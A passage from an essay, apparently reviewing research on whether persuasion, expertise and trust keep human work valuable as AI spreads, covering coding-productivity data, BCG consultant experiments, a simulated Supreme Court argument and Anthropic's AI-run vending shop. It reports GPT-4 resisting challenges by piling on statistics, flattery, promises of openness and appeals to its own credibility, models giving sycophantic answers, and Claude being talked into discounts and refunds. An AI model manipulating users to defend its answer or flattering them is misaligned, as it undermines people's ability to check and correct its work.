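Each step along the way needs a person to do something, such as review a change or decide that a version is ready, and the gain shrinks at each one. Demirer and colleagues express how badly extra code substitutes for that human effort as an *elasticity of substitution*, which they estimate at 0.25. A value of 1 or more would mean that enough extra code could make up for any shortage of human effort. At 0.25 it can't. If AI's output *A* and the human effort *H* count equally, and both start at 1, then the finished output is

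(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises finished output by 21%. Multiplying *A* by ten raises it by 26%, and no amount of further code raises it beyond that. People can do better by moving the hours they save into the slow stage, as Sirk does when he fills them with a third company's meetings.

The comparison wasn't randomised, and developers may adopt new tools just when they are getting busy. The researchers checked for this with a tool unrelated to AI, and its adopters' commits settled 23% higher. That is much less than the 109% increase they found for AI agents that work alongside the developer, but close to the effect on releases, so the true gain in finished software could be quite small.

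Demirer and colleagues then looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have multiplied since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fail to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find and adopt good ones, but the researchers can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

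The claim about persuasion depends heavily on which of these is right. If the apps are good and nobody notices them, their makers lack the ability to win attention, and the sceptics have a strong case. If the apps are bad, the makers lacked expertise or taste. Code review, the stage that slows down releases, also depends mostly on expertise, because the reviewer is looking for mistakes. The study supports the idea that the work AI can't do sets the pace, but it doesn't show that this work is persuasion.

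### Somebody to catch the mistakes

If checking is the slow stage, expertise should be gaining value. Dubach's *The Impossible Backhand* argues this using an AI-made clip of a tennis match. He thought the clip was indistinguishable from real footage, but a colleague who had played competitively as a junior said at once that nobody hits a backhand like that.

Dubach's main evidence is an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those using it worked 25.1% faster and produced 40% better results. On a task that didn't suit it, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than colleagues without it. The two kinds of task looked similar, so a consultant needed to know the subject to tell when to distrust GPT-4.

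He goes too far when he says AI work has a quality ceiling that models can't easily pass. He cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. Human experts score roughly 90% in their own fields, and the best models in February 2026 scored under 50%. Anthropic now reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

Better models needn't make checkers redundant, though. Suppose an expert catches 80% of a model's mistakes. If 25 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, she prevents 20 bad decisions. If only two are wrong, she prevents 1.6, and her employer may wonder why it pays her. But if the firm now produces 1,000 recommendations because they cost so little, she prevents 16, almost as many as before, though she has to read ten times as much. Her value depends on how fast the number of recommendations grows compared with how fast the error rate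 falls, and on how much each mistake costs, which for one wrong pump could be more than a year of checking.

She also has to hold her ground. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Warwick recorded what happened when BCG consultants questioned GPT-4's work, according to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When 72 of them asked the model to justify or clarify its advice, it defended its original answer harder the more they pushed:

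1. It supplied more statistics and other information in favour of its conclusion.
2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, without changing its conclusion.
3. If the consultant still persisted, it used a wider range of appeals, including claims about its own credibility and talk of what "we" had worked out together.

Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave in, so the study shows how GPT-4 argued but not how well its arguments worked. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants. If 72 is the number who challenged the model, fewer than a third did. A newer model may concede more readily than GPT-4 or argue better.

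Fortune (2026) reports a seemingly opposite complaint. Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona asked several models for guidance on workplace problems and got fashionable answers that fitted the jargon better than the situation. They say that a model won't push back when everyone in the room has become comfortable. A model can have both faults, stubbornly defending its own recommendation while never questioning the user's initial assumptions. A good colleague would question those assumptions and be willing to change the recommendation.

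Part of the consultants' mistake was to check the model's answer by asking the model itself, which gave it another chance to persuade them. The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the answer. An engineer who doubts a model's estimate of when a pump will fail should look at the maintenance log. To do that, she needs to know what a worn bearing looks like in the log, and conversational skill can't replace that knowledge.

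### A model before the Supreme Court

The case of the consultants also suggests that persuasion may offer little protection from AI, which has already raised more money than professional canvassers in a text chat. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky tested AI on a much more prestigious kind of persuasion, oral argument before the US Supreme Court. He had argued *Williams v. Reed* there in October 2024. In 2025, as he describes in *Automating oral argument*, he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the main precedents and a few tips on how to address the Court, and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He then had a synthetic voice read the answers and inserted them into the real recording between the justices' questions.

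Unikowsky concluded that Claude would be an "above-average Supreme Court advocate". It never stumbled, knew the record thoroughly and made some clever arguments that he hadn't thought of. He also told it to give three reasons why the amendment that ended Prohibition, which was irrelevant to the case, supported his side. Claude gave three immediately, and he doubted that he could have done better in six hours.

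This test doesn't show that Claude could persuade a judge. Only Unikowsky compared the two performances, and one of them was his own. He left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers and cleaned up the recording. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, also point to the heavy editing and to places where Claude missed a justice's point. The justices' follow-up questions targeted weak points in Unikowsky's answers, so Claude seldom had to defend its own. At a real hearing, a justice who noticed a weakness in one of Claude's answers would have asked about it.

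A hearing like this also may not decide much. Unikowsky himself says that the written brief usually matters more, and uses this to argue that courts would risk little by allowing AI. The law professor Mitu Gulati, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback*, thinks the justices have read everything beforehand and finds it "hard to imagine oral argument changed anybody's vote". If that is true, some of the best-paid persuaders in the United States are often speaking to judges who have already made up their minds.

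AI-assisted writing has succeeded in court at least once. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?* describes how someone in California without a lawyer used AI tools to get a $55,000 judgment overturned on appeal. One success can't show how often such appeals succeed, since podcasts seldom feature people who lose with AI's help.

Unikowsky's best argument is that when both sides use AI, the better case is more likely to win. Suppose one lawyer would perform at 7 out of 10 and the other at 4. If AI brings both to 8, the judge hears good arguments from both sides. But an employer would no longer have a reason to hire the first lawyer for her three-point advantage, even though the work in court is still entirely persuasion.

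### Trust, responsibility, presence and authority

*Trust Me*, an essay on lawyers' ethics by a teacher of the subject, accepts that AI will soon do much of the knowledge-based work. It argues that part of what will remain is the credibility Aristotle called *ethos*, which depends on the audience trusting the speaker. Clients and judges learn over time whether they can trust a lawyer's word.

Experiments have hardly tested this kind of trust, because they mostly bring strangers together once. The closest thing to a test is *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, in which people took a quiz while an AI or a human tried to steer them towards particular answers. The AI became less persuasive as the quiz went on. The researchers suggest that people may have learned to recognise its style, or that the novelty wore off. The decline hints that familiarity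 can work against a machine, though it was measured within a single quiz. But a machine can also build a good record. If a model's advice on pumps had been right forty times in a row, the head of operations might reasonably trust it more than an engineer who joined last month.

People can also lose others' trust by relying on AI. After the Supreme Court lawyer Neal Katyal gave a talk about using AI to prepare for a tariff case, one critic told Bloomberg Government that Katyal had damaged his credibility with the justices. The critic objected more to the impression he gave that he could manipulate the justices than to his use of the software.

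*Trust Me* also argues that some clients value a lawyer who shares the weight of a hard decision by feeling responsible for it, which is different from being liable if things go wrong. It admits that clients who want only technical answers will have less use for human lawyers. Many managers would also value liability. If the new pump floods the building, the company can dismiss the engineer who recommended it, but it can't usefully dismiss Claude. This argument is plausible, but none of the persuasion experiments gave people anyone to hold to account, so nobody knows how much accountability adds. The label experiments come closest, but they only varied who people thought had written the text. Responsibility can also become a formality. A firm could have one person sign a hundred AI recommendations a day, and the BCG consultants show how a model might persuade that person to sign.

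There is only a little research on how much it matters to be there in person. Video had a small advantage over text in political messages, which is a bad sign for anyone relying on a warm manner, but watching a recording of a stranger is very different from talking to a colleague face to face. Unikowsky dismisses the idea that judges and lawyers form real connections in court, and he thinks it would be wrong for such a connection to decide a case that binds other people. That is a good argument about courts, but it applies less well to a company choosing a consultant it will have to work with for two years, because getting on with the consultant is part of what the company is buying.

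Rules, rather than skill, determine who has the authority to decide. In March 2025 a man representing himself before a New York appeals court tried to have an AI avatar argue for him without asking first, and the judges were displeased. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a year later, during a hearing in another case, Justice Samuel Alito asked Unikowsky whether Claude should decide that case. Courts can reserve both arguing and deciding cases for humans for as long as they like.

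In an office, however, authority protects the person who decides, and someone else usually does the persuading. The head of operations signs the order for the pump. If the rules require a human signature, her job is safer, but the engineer's isn't, because a model could write the memo and answer her questions. She may even be busier, since drafts are now so easy to produce that she has twenty proposals to choose from instead of five.

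Anthropic gave Claude the authority to run a vending business in its office, setting prices and ordering stock, as The Argument describes. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked it into stocking tungsten cubes and got discounts by claiming to have discount codes. Once the discount problem was solved, the shop gave out too many refunds. Anyone with the power to spend money has to be able to refuse people, and Claude was much too easy to persuade. The business lost money for months until Anthropic added a second AI, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, to monitor profits. The shop eventually made a profit, although Seymour Cash also allowed excessive refunds.
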